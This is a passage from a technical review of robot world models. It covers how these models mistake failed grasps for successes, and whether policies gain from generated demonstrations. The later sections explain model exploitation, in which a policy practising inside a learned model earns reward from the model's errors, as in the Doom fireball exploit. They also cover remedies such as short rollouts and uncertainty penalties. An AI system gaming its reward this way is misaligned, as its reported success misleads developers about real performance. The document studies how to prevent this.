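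In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether released models could distinguish successful actions from failing ones. They altered the commands in successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. Some altered sequences still succeeded, so they executed each one to check the outcome.

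The simulation tests used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts images, actions and a value for how likely the task is to succeed. After further training on the official data, the model gave 80% of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5 and was no better than chance at ranking a success above a failure. Adding the altered sequences to the training data reduced the 80% to 30%, and the model then ranked a success above a failure about 74% of the time. However, the share of successful attempts it marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Across four separately trained models, the share of failures valued above 0.5 averaged 38%, so the model that scored 30% was better than average.

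A model can also score low on optimism because it is too pessimistic. On another group of simulated tasks, Cosmos Policy gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also marked more than 99% of successes as failures. An optimism score therefore needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, the share of successes marked as failures.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical Franka arm that picked up and placed a cup. This time they checked whether the generated images were closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. A model trained only on successful demonstrations generated success-like images for 27 of 30 failing sequences. Adding the altered sequences to the training data reduced this to 10 in one trained model and 12 in another. This is a large improvement, but on a single task.

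The type of failure data made a big difference. In a simulated comparison with equal numbers of failures and equal training, the average gap between the values for successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with fresh failures from a policy. An altered demonstration starts from the same scene as a successful one, so only the commands can explain the different outcome. A policy's failures may come from different scenes, so a model can learn to associate failure with the scene instead of the action.

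*Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when contact fails, pretrained world models barely outperform a predictor that assumes nothing moves. Making many real grasps fail on purpose is slow, so developers may want to simulate failures with a physics engine. The researchers generated 62,000 simulated trajectories that include slips, pushes and lost contact. Training on these improved PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, by 1.04 decibels on the real recordings in DROID and by 0.68 decibels on 300 videos of real failures. The gain on failure videos doesn't show how many predicted outcomes changed from wrong to right. The researchers also found that failures and successes play complementary roles in training, so failures can't simply replace successful demonstrations.

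Other developers also include failures in training data. XPENG adds failed and recovered attempts to its simulator's training data but keeps them out of the demonstrations that its policy imitates. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) gives examples of its world model generating failures from faulty commands, but selected examples can't show how often it does so. Adding failures also doesn't guarantee accurate outcomes. About 20% of the attempts in WorldOracle's AgiBot training recordings were failed or poorly executed, and the models still got many outcomes wrong.

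A policy trained inside a world model with success bias could learn to exploit the false successes, and a developer who used the model to grade policies could overrate clumsy ones.

### Physical laws or familiar cases?

A model that had learned how friction and grip force work could predict a slip it had never seen, whereas one that imitates similar recordings would probably generate a lift, because the most similar recordings show lifts. In 2024, Kang and colleagues published an influential test of whether video generators learn physical rules or imitate similar examples. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) summarises this and later work as showing that larger video models still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics beyond their training data and instead generated something like the nearest familiar example.

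*Phantom* (2026) suggests that the training objective causes physical errors, since predicting the next frame rewards plausible images without explicitly requiring correct physics. A newer experiment counts against the simplest form of this hypothesis. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) trained a video model on an object that moves only because its support moves, and measured the object's position in millimetres. The training objective contained no physical law, yet on unseen cases the generated motion obeyed a nonlinear law whose nonlinear terms accounted for only 0.74% of the object's squared displacement in training. Ordinary video training can therefore teach a model a subtle law, at least in a carefully controlled scene with one kind of motion.

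A model that has learned a physical law may still break it in some rollouts. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* finds that researchers can tell from a video model's internal activity whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the model's own output breaks the same physical laws. The errors may therefore come partly from how the model generates video, not only from gaps in what it has learned.

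It can also be hard to test how models behave outside the familiar range. *PhysWeep* (2026) tested video generators on particular physical quantities, such as how fast a pendulum swings, both inside and outside a chosen range. Only one of LTX-Video's 110 attempts at out-of-range pendulums produced a clip that met the study's criteria for analysis, so the test can't show whether the model falls back on the nearest familiar speed or fails in some other way.

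The model in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* failed to produce the swing when it started from a single frame, possibly in part because a still image doesn't show how fast something is moving. This may matter for robots because three of the five models tested on the AgiBot G2 (IRASim, DreamDojo and Cosmos 3) start each new chunk from just one earlier frame. If a peach is rolling when one chunk ends, that frame may not show whether the peach should keep rolling or lie still.

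## Does one round of world-model data make a robot policy better?

In most published tests, adding demonstrations generated by a world model to real ones raised a robot policy's average success, but generated demonstrations alone worked less well than real ones. These gains came even though world models often get the outcome of a grasp wrong. How much a policy gains depends on the task, the type of policy and what the world model has learned that the real demonstrations don't show. The tests are far too small to detect a change in rare failures.

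### From a photograph to a demonstration

In *DREAMGEN*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a four-step pipeline developed mainly at NVIDIA. They first fine-tune a video generator, usually the open model WAN2.1, on recordings of people operating the target robot. This teaches the generator how the robot looks and moves. To keep it from forgetting what it learned from web video, they freeze its original weights and train a small set of additional ones.

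Next, someone photographs the workspace with the object in a new position. The generator takes the photograph and an instruction such as "pick up the peach" and produces a video of the robot following the instruction.

An inverse dynamics model then labels the video with actions, one short stretch at a time. By default, it learns from the same robot recordings as the generator does.

Finally, a policy trains on the labelled videos, which are called neural trajectories. The videos include no readings of the robot's joints, so the developers set those inputs to zero. When the developers also use real demonstrations, they draw half of the training examples from each dataset, regardless of the datasets' sizes. With 720 real and 240,000 generated demonstrations, for example, the policy trains on each real one about 333 times as often as each generated one.

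### What the policies gained

Those numbers come from the largest test, on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks. The "real" demonstrations here are recordings from the simulator. The policy was GR00T N1, a VLA from NVIDIA.

| Recorded demonstrations per task | Success without generated data | Success with 240,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
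| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

Jang and colleagues found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of generated data, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The largest generated set was 333 times the size of the smallest recorded set.

Each recorded demonstration raised success far more than each generated one. Adding 1,680 recorded demonstrations, which took the number per task from 30 to 100, raised success by 14.6 points. Adding 240,000 generated demonstrations to the original 30 per task raised it by 5.9 points. Generating them took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes each.

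The effect also varied widely between tasks. With 300 recorded demonstrations per task, generated data raised average success from 23% to 40% on the eight pick-and-place tasks, but only from 63% to 66% on the other 16. Success fell on seven of the 24 tasks, including opening a single door, which dropped from 59% to 47%. The percentages imply about 100 trials per task, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

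On physical robots, the researchers started with 10 to 13 real demonstrations per task, or 25 for folding a towel. They compared GR00T N1 trained with and without generated data. They also trained it on the full set of real demonstrations, which had 40 or 50 per task for the SO-100 and 100 per task for the other robots.

| Robot | Tasks | Few real demonstrations | With generated data added | Full real set |
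|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% | 38% |

On the humanoid and the Franka, generated data closed less than half of the performance gap between the small real set and the full one. On the SO-100, it beat the full set because of one task, tic-tac-toe, where the score rose from 25% to 65%.

These figures are average scores over 10 trials per task, with partial credit. In the hammering task, the robot earns half a point for picking up the hammer and a full point for hitting the nail. A score of 50% could mean that the policy always picks up the hammer but never hits the nail, or that it hits the nail in half the trials and fails to pick up the hammer in the rest.

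Ten trials of a single task would give a margin of error of about 30 points if each trial were scored pass or fail. Partial credit narrows this somewhat, but the consistency of the results is better evidence than any single score. Across three types of policy, generated data raised the score in 16 of 19 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. The drop was from 35% to 15%, on a hammering task with Diffusion Policy, a smaller model. The 19 comparisons are not fully independent, because different policies trained on the same generated videos.

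The researchers also tried to teach the humanoid new behaviours. They fine-tuned the generator on 2,884 recordings, all of pick-and-place, then used it to generate 50 videos for each of 14 other tasks, such as watering flowers and ironing a shirt. GR00T N1 trained on those videos alone scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the same policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings. In a similar test with 13 tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, the score rose from 0% to 28.5%.

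Partial credit matters even more in this test. The untrained behaviours scored above zero partly because the robot earned half a point for picking up the bottle in "pour water". In "light candle", it earned full marks for grasping the lighter and approaching the candle. The scores show that the robot learned movements nobody had demonstrated on it, but not that it completed 43% of its attempts. The test also didn't include a policy trained on real demonstrations of the new behaviours, so it can't show how many real demonstrations the generated videos would replace.

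### Where new information can come from

It may seem odd that a policy can learn anything from a model that learned from the same demonstrations. Suppose a world model sees only the demonstrations $D$ and generates a dataset $G$ without any other input. Let $W$ stand for whatever the policy needs to know about the world. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(W;G) \le I(W;D),$$

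where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In this case, $G$ contains nothing about the world that was not already in $D$. The policy might still improve, because training rarely extracts everything from a dataset, and varied copies can keep the policy from memorising accidental details. But a new skill has to come from somewhere else.

In DreamGen, new information can come from web video. The generator's training video probably includes many people pouring water, while the policy's own recordings show only pick-and-place. New photographs also add information, since each one records where a real object lies and what the surroundings look like. An instruction adds little information, but it determines which parts of what the generator has learned end up in the training data.

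The RoboCasa results fit this explanation. Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that a policy needs about 930 recorded demonstrations to match the 20.6% it reached on generated data alone. So the 240,000 generated demonstrations were slightly less useful than the 1,200 recorded ones that the world model had trained on. But generated data added 8 points for a policy that already had 7,200 recorded demonstrations, so it must have contained something useful that those lacked or that training had not extracted from them. The new starting positions, the web video and the world model's 1,200 training demonstrations could all have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

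*RoboDream* (Ye, Xue et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. The method takes the arm's movement from an existing recording and renders a video of the arm alone. A world model then fills in the rest of the scene, using this video, a picture of the target workspace and pictures of the objects. This can turn an old recording of a robot lifting a marker in another laboratory into a video of a robot lifting your cube from your table.

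They tested Diffusion Policy on four tasks with a Franka arm, with 20 trials per policy and half credit for partial success.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations from the target workspace | 36.3% |
| 100 recordings from other laboratories, unaltered | 0% |
| 100 recordings with generated scenes and objects | 15.0% |
| 50 real demonstrations and the unaltered recordings | 45.0% |
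| 50 real demonstrations and the altered recordings | 62.5% |

The last two rows use the same recorded movements. Adding them unaltered gained about 9 points over the 50 real demonstrations alone, and changing the scenes and objects gained another 17.5. The world model made old movements relevant to a new workspace. It needed no video from that workspace because it had been trained on about 40,000 episodes from DROID, the dataset of real robot recordings.

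The method also works with movements that an operator mimes in an empty workspace. Collecting 50 of these took 55 minutes, compared with about two hours for 50 real demonstrations, because nobody had to put the objects back. Policies trained on the mimed demonstrations scored 32.5%, close to the 36.3% for real ones. But the operator isn't holding anything, and the world model adds a peach that follows the hand, so the video shows no slips or recoveries.

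### What wrong action labels do

In a pipeline like DreamGen, the video may be wrong, or the labels may not match it. Systematically wrong labels act like the slightly wrong rule in the analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues. A policy that minimises squared error learns a weighted average of the right and wrong commands. If half of the training examples are generated and their labels are 4 millimetres too far left, the policy reaches 2 millimetres too far left, however many videos it trains on. Policies that learn a range of possible commands, as Diffusion Policy does, may instead reach correctly on some attempts and 4 millimetres too far left on others.

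Systematic errors are likely wherever the images leave out something important. A gripper closed on a peach looks much the same whether it is holding the fruit lightly or squeezing hard, so the inverse dynamics model can only estimate the force from similar recordings. Those recordings may also cover too few tasks. For all their humanoid experiments, Jang and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model trained only on pick-and-place, even to label hammering, wiping and pouring.

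To find out whether the generated videos or their labels were the bigger problem, they replayed the inferred commands on a simulated copy of the humanoid. They concluded that video quality was usually the bottleneck, and the labels less often, but gave no error rates for either. Accurate labels can't correct a bad video. For example, if a generated peach sticks to the side of the gripper, even a perfect inverse dynamics model will produce commands for a grasp that would fail.

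An action-conditioned world model needs no labelling step, because it generates the video from commands that are already known. But the video may still show the wrong result of those commands, particularly for objects, as happened in the comparison of seven models with real recordings.

### Replacing real demonstrations with generated ones

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in *DexTouch-WM*, using a world model that predicts video and the pressure on a robot hand. They trained one group of policies on 200 real demonstrations per task. For a second group, they replaced 100 of those demonstrations with generated versions. Each generated version used the starting images and commands of a real demonstration, so only the predicted consequences could differ.

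They compared two versions of the world model, one adapted to the tasks using 200 robot recordings and the other using 100 robot recordings and 100 recordings of people wearing touch-sensitive gloves. The scores below are averages over four tasks and include partial credit.

| Policy | All real | Half generated, robot-adapted model | Half generated, model adapted on robots and people |
|---|---|---|---|
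| FTP-1, built to use touch | 73% | 69% | 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| X-VLA, another VLA | 50% | 51% | 40% |

Generated demonstrations were at best about as good as the real ones they replaced. Each average covers only 40 attempts, so most of the differences in the table could be chance. Five people scored every attempt, which makes the scoring more reliable but doesn't add attempts. X-VLA showed an unusually large gap on standing a bottle upright, scoring 60% after training on real data and 0% after training with the second world model. But we should expect a few extreme results among 24 comparisons on individual tasks.

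Nobody trained a policy on the 100 remaining real demonstrations alone, so we can't tell whether the generated ones helped, hurt or made no difference. The experiment does show that the value of generated data depends on the policy, because replacing half the data with output from the second world model lowered FTP-1's score by about 4 points and $\pi_{0.5}$'s by about 13.

In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026), generated data came closer to matching real data. The starting policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, already succeeded in at least a fifth of its attempts at each of the five tasks. From a starting image, the policy generates several short sequences of commands, and the world model predicts the result of each. A learned scoring model picks the best one and keeps it only if it is clearly better than expected. The policy then trains on the selected segments.

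Selection explains how a policy can improve by imitating its own proposals. If 30% of its proposals are good and the scores are perfect, the best of four is good with probability

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

The new information comes from the world model's predictions and the scores, but the scores are imperfect. When the task was to place a marker in a cup, the reward model that supplied the training labels sometimes missed small placement errors.

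On average, the policy trained on 1,000 generated segments per task came within 4% of one trained on 1,000 segments of real recordings. Training on both sets together raised average success by 11% over training on real data alone. But the combined set had 2,000 segments per task, so some of that gain may come from having more data of any kind. A comparison with a policy trained on 2,000 real segments per task would have settled this.

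Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on 50 real attempts per task by the same policy before using it to generate segments. They describe the improvement as needing no real-world interaction, which is true only of the step that generates the segments. Someone repeating the method on a new task would have to run the robot first.

### When more generated data stops helping

In the RoboCasa test, the success rate was still rising at 240,000 generated demonstrations. RoboDream's gains levelled off much earlier. With the number of real demonstrations fixed at 50, its average score rose from 62.5% with 100 generated demonstrations to about 73% with 200, and hardly changed with 300 or 400.

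The two methods add different kinds of data as their datasets grow. DreamGen's simulated demonstrations began from randomised object positions, so a larger set covered more starting points. RoboDream selected old recordings whose instructions resembled the new task, beginning with the closest matches, so the later ones were probably less relevant. All the recordings also had to fit the same workspace. Ye and colleagues suggest that the plateau came from either the limited variety of the recorded movements or the remaining gap between generated and real video.

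Jain and colleagues trained policies to pour coffee beans into a bowl, increasing the number of generated segments from 1,000 to 2,000 and then 5,000. The success rate, measured over 20 trials per policy, rose with each increase and eventually passed that of the policy trained on 1,000 real segments. But they also used a peak learning rate ten times as high for runs with at least 5,000 segments, and shortened the smaller runs to avoid overfitting. The improvement at 5,000 can't all be credited to the additional data.

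The earlier calculation for a generator without a tail predicts a plateau, because more samples stop helping once they cover what the generator can produce. None of these experiments measured the tail, so the plateau in RoboDream could have another cause. A developer can check for a plateau cheaply by training a policy on half of the generated data. If that policy does as well as one trained on all of it, doubling the full set is unlikely to help, and new photographs, movements or real recordings are a better use of the money.

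### Which world model generates the data

*WorldArena* (2026) compares 14 world models on the quality of their videos and on their usefulness for tasks such as training policies. It found that high visual quality doesn't necessarily make a model useful. *BWM* (2026) introduces a newer action-conditioned world model and reports its results on this benchmark, taking the other models' results from *WorldArena*.

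For the training-data test, each world model generated 25 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. A $\pi_{0.5}$ policy trained on them, then attempted each task 100 times. The video score in the table, from 0 to 100, is an average of 16 measures.

| Source of training data | Video score | Adjust bottle | Click bell | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
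| None | – | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Real data | – | 77% | 66% | 71.5% |
| Genie Envisioner | 43.7 | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| TesserAct | 53.2 | 1% | 35% | 18% |
| Wan 2.2 | 54.5 | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| Vidar | 51.6 | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| RoboMaster | 51.8 | 7% | 68% | 37.5% |
| WoW | 54.9 | 45% | 71% | 58% |
| BWM | 63.5 | 98% | 91% | 94.5% |

Wan 2.2 and WoW have nearly the same video score, but policies trained on their output succeeded in 28% and 58% of attempts, respectively. Jang and colleagues, who scored videos on how well they followed instructions and obeyed physics, found a closer link between video quality and policy success. But half of the eight models they compared had not been fine-tuned on the robot and scored near the bottom, which makes a correlation easier to find. The video score in the table also includes measures such as aesthetic quality, which may matter little to a policy. Most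 of the lower-scoring models take text instead of robot commands, so their results probably reflect errors in the action labels as well as in the video.

BWM's 94.5% is 23 points higher than the 71.5% for real data, though "real" has a limited meaning here because the tasks exist only in a simulator. The comparison doesn't include the number of real demonstrations used, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to data quality. With 100 attempts per task, chance in the trials can't explain the gap, but the benchmark covers only two tasks, and another batch of 25 generated demonstrations could have given a different result.

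A test on a physical robot is more informative. The BWM team trained a policy called MOTIF on 50 real demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as folding a towel and stacking cups, then added 40 generated demonstrations from one of four world models. Each policy had 25 trials per task.

| Training data | Average success | Fold towel |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 50.7% | 64% |
| Real and WorldGym | 46.7% | 28% |
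| Real and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 52.0% | 64% |
| Real and Ctrl-World | 53.3% | 72% |
| Real and BWM | 71.0% | 88% |

BWM raised success on all six tasks, and its gain of 20 points over 150 trials is much larger than chance would normally produce. The other three models added just as many demonstrations but changed the average by no more than 4 points, so the larger dataset can't explain the gain. With WorldGym, success at folding a towel fell by 36 points even though every real demonstration stayed in the training set. Poor generated data can therefore do harm even when all the real data is kept.

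The BWM team fine-tuned the competing models itself, and other groups might get better results from them. BWM's reported score of 58% for wiping a whiteboard isn't possible with 25 pass-or-fail trials, but correcting it to 56% or 60% would move the average by only a third of a point. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) extends the benchmark to real robots and touch, so an outside group can now make comparisons like this one.

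### Average success and rare failures

These one-round experiments measure average scores on a few tasks, and they provide fairly good evidence that generated data can improve those scores. Measuring rare failures would require far larger tests.

If a policy crushes a peach in 1% of attempts, a test with 25 trials has a 78% chance of showing no crushed peaches. If training on generated data doubled that rate, the chance would still be 60%. Researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

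Success rates can also hide harmful failures, because a gripper that misses a piece of fruit and one that crushes it may both score zero. Average success could rise from 50% to 70% while the robot missed the fruit less often but crushed it more often.

Generated data is probably weakest here. Most of the methods above prompt for a successful demonstration, reuse the movements of one, or keep only the highest-scoring segments. These methods can teach the policy a smoother grasp, but they provide few examples of what to do after a slip. World models also tend to turn failed grasps into successes, so even a video that should show a slip may not.

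The physical tests also cover a limited range of conditions. In the humanoid experiments, the researchers moved the objects around within the same marked area during training and testing. Such a test would not include a wet peach or a worn gripper pad unless the researchers introduced one. To find out whether generated data affects recovery from slips, researchers would have to cause slips on purpose and compare how often policies trained with and without that data recover.

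## What goes wrong when a policy practises inside a fixed world model?

A policy that practises inside a world model can learn to earn rewards from the model's errors, which is called model exploitation. Copying generated demonstrations is less risky because the policy meets the errors only as often as they occur in the data, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever earned a high reward. Suppose that in one generated video out of 200, the peach jumps into the gripper before the fingers close. A policy that copies all 200 videos will mostly learn to grasp, but one that practises inside the world model can hit on the same false success, earn a reward for it, and repeat it until it hardly grasps at all.

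A policy's score inside a world model can be too high even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose every strategy available to the policy would really succeed half the time, and the model's estimate of each success rate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 10 strategies, the one with the highest estimate appears about 8 points better than it is. With 100 the gap is about 13 points, and with 1,000 it is about 16. The more thoroughly the policy searches, the more its score inside the model overstates its score on the robot.

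In Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990, an agent learns from real experience, fits a model to that experience, and also learns from steps the model predicts. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) describe Dyna as the special case of their method where each generated rollout lasts one step. That single step starts from a state the agent has really visited, so errors cannot build up.

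### The fireballs that never came

Ha and Schmidhuber replaced the whole environment with a learned one in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of their preprint *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

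In their world model, one network compressed each image into a short code, and another predicted the next code and whether the player would die. Both learned from recordings of random play. A very small policy then practised entirely inside the world model, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the versions that survived longest.

In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that extinguished it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that nothing in the real game works like this. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The world model only approximated the game and couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. The policy also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, so it could learn which movements made the predictor predict a harmless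 future.

The remedy was to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model generates unlikely outcomes. Fireballs then move less predictably, so a trick that depends on one particular prediction stops working reliably.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
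| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy played almost perfectly inside the model but did no better in the real game than a random policy, which survived 210 steps. The model probably also generated fewer fireballs at this setting.

Randomness makes accurate predictions worse along with the exploitable ones. Inside the noisier model, the player sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score was 31% lower than at 1.15. Scores inside the model can't be used to choose the best temperature, because they fall as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber found it only by testing the policies in the real game. Such tests are easy to run in Doom, but on a robot they bring back the trials that the world model was meant to replace.

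### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues worked out how far a policy's score inside a model can differ from its real score. For a policy $\pi$, let $\hat\eta[\pi]$ be the expected total reward inside the model and $\eta[\pi]$ the real one. Then

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

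Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, so roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. The term $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error on the states that the data-collecting policy visited, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from that policy's. Both $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_\pi$ range from 0 to 1.

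A gain inside the model guarantees a real gain only if it is larger than the bracketed expression. That expression grows with the model's error and with the policy's distance from the recorded behaviour. It also grows with the square of the number of steps that matter, because errors early in a rollout affect every later step, as in the earlier bound on rollout drift.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 100. If $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_\pi$ are both only 0.01, the bracket is about 598, so the bound guarantees nothing.

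Model-Based Policy Optimization, or MBPO, the method that Janner and colleagues propose, therefore starts each rollout from a recorded real state and continues it for only $k$ steps. Their bound for these branched rollouts simplifies to

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and five-step rollouts, the factor on the model's error falls from about 20,000 to 1,000. A policy can still collect a false reward, but only for a few steps before the next rollout puts it back in a real situation.

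Rollouts can also be too short. The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, because a longer rollout shows more of what the new policy would do and relies less on the situations the old policy reached. Comparing the two terms shows that one more step pays only while

$$\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}.$$

If $\varepsilon_\pi$ is 0.10 and $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is 0.10 or more, the bound is best when the model isn't used at all. Without a measurement of $\varepsilon_{m'}$, Janner and colleagues had to assume the worst case, $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$, which is always too large to justify using the model. They then measured how a model's error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data. The case for short rollouts therefore depends on that measurement as much as on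 the theorem.

MBPO was tested on simulated bodies that learn to walk or hop. On the four-legged Ant, it performed as well after 300,000 simulator steps as a strong method without a model did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, it worked best when rollouts lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The Hopper policy's scores inside the model closely tracked its scores in the simulator, so it was apparently not exploiting the model's errors.

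MBPO also drew predictions from several models at random, so an exploit had to work in more than one of them. It kept collecting real experience and refitting the models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, practical versions often use 5 to 20 generated steps for every real one but still need the real steps to counter the model's bias.

Short rollouts protect a robot policy less well when the world model's error comes immediately. If a generated peach sticks to the gripper on contact, a five-step rollout that starts just before contact is long enough for the policy to exploit the error. Short rollouts also rarely reach the end of a task, so the policy needs a second network, a value function, to estimate the reward still to come. A false success can raise that estimate and so influence decisions many steps earlier.

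### Charging for uncertainty

With a fixed world model, no new recording will ever correct an error that the policy has found. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by charging the policy for entering situations where the model may be wrong. They replace the reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the price. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised score inside the model can't exceed its real score, so exploiting an error doesn't pay. The policy can still leave familiar territory when the expected reward is worth the charge.

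With $\lambda = 2$ and a reward of 1 for lifting the peach, a proper grasp with $u = 0.1$ earns 0.8. Hovering beside the peach until it sticks, with $u = 0.6$, earns −0.2. But if the model's uncertainty is as low for hovering as for the grasp, hovering also earns 0.8, so the penalty does not deter the exploit.

In practice nobody knows the true error, so MOPO estimates it. It trains several models that each predict the next state and a margin of error, and it uses the largest margin as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they set $\lambda$ by hand. The estimate also counts real randomness as model error, so a policy may avoid a grasp with an unpredictable outcome even if the model has correctly learned how unpredictable it is.

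MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets from simulated walking and hopping tasks. MOPO's average score was 37 and MBPO's was 24, on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The exception was a set of Hopper recordings that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and imitating the recordings scored 112. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty for use on physical robots.

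### Distrusting unfamiliar actions

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) checked whether MOPO's estimate follows the model's true error on two simulated tasks that differ from those in the recordings, such as jumping when the data show only running. The estimate didn't predict the error accurately on either task.

COMBO, their alternative, doesn't estimate uncertainty. It lowers the value function wherever generated rollouts go more often than the real recordings do. In the simplest version, each update subtracts

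$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

from the value of an action. Here $\rho$ is how often the action occurs in generated rollouts, $d$ is how often it occurs in real data, and $d_f$ is its frequency in the mixture used for training. Suppose half of that mixture is real. If hovering makes up 10% of the generated actions but only 0.1% of the real ones, its value falls by about $2\beta$. An action that is equally common in both keeps its value, and one that is more common in the real data gains.

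In one test, a simulated robot arm had to close a door after learning from recordings of policies trained to open it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts and MOPO in 66%. MOReL, which ends a rollout once its uncertainty passes a threshold, succeeded in 43%. In another test, the arm had to open a door using camera images. When trained only on expert recordings, COMBO succeeded in 97% of attempts, while LOMPO, an image-based method with an uncertainty penalty, never succeeded. Both methods reached 100% with more varied recordings.

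COMBO avoids bad uncertainty estimates by penalising unfamiliar actions instead. It does this even when the model predicts the result correctly, and it barely penalises familiar actions that the model gets wrong. The second weakness matters for robots because world models show missed grasps as successes even in ordinary scenes. If the recordings contain many attempts to close the gripper near a peach, a slightly misplaced grasp looks familiar and keeps its inflated value.

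The method's guarantee also requires a large enough $\beta$, and it weakens as the model's bias grows. COMBO scored lower than some other methods for a two-legged walker whose recordings came from random behaviour, with 7 compared with 14 for MOPO and 37 for MOReL.

### Practising inside generated video

These methods came from small models of simulated bodies. *WMPO* (2025) trains VLAs by reinforcement learning entirely inside a world model that generates video. It argues that world models should predict pixels because earlier ones that predicted compressed states were too abstract.

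In *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model with fixed parameters scores several attempts at the same task. The learning algorithm, GRPO, then compares each score with the group's average and makes the above-average attempts more likely.

Such group comparisons can amplify a single error. Suppose eight attempts all miss the peach, but the world model shows one of them lifting it. The average score is 1/8, so the false success is 7/8 above average and each failure is 1/8 below. The false success therefore gets seven times as much weight as any one failure. If the model showed all eight misses as lifts, every score would equal the average and the policy would learn nothing. A world model that wrongly shows success only for certain movements steers the policy towards them.

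Even so, practice inside a generated world can help a lot. Kang and colleagues ran WMPO on $\pi_0$, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, and the resulting policies averaged 59% success across five robot simulators. A policy trained only in the simulators, with a limited number of attempts, averaged 25%. Neither figure comes from a physical robot. On LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of long tasks, WMPO's success fell from 67% to 50% as its generated rollouts lengthened to 200 steps, which fits the argument for keeping them short.

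In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues applied a similar approach to the video game Minecraft with Dreamer 4. Its policy learned to obtain diamonds by practising only inside a world model fitted to recorded play. However, the game's rules are simpler than the physics of contact between a gripper and soft fruit.

### Convincing videos and bad choices

A planner can run into the same problem without training a policy. It generates the result of each candidate action and picks the action with the best-looking result, so it favours actions that the model's errors make look better than they are. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies when such choices can be trusted.

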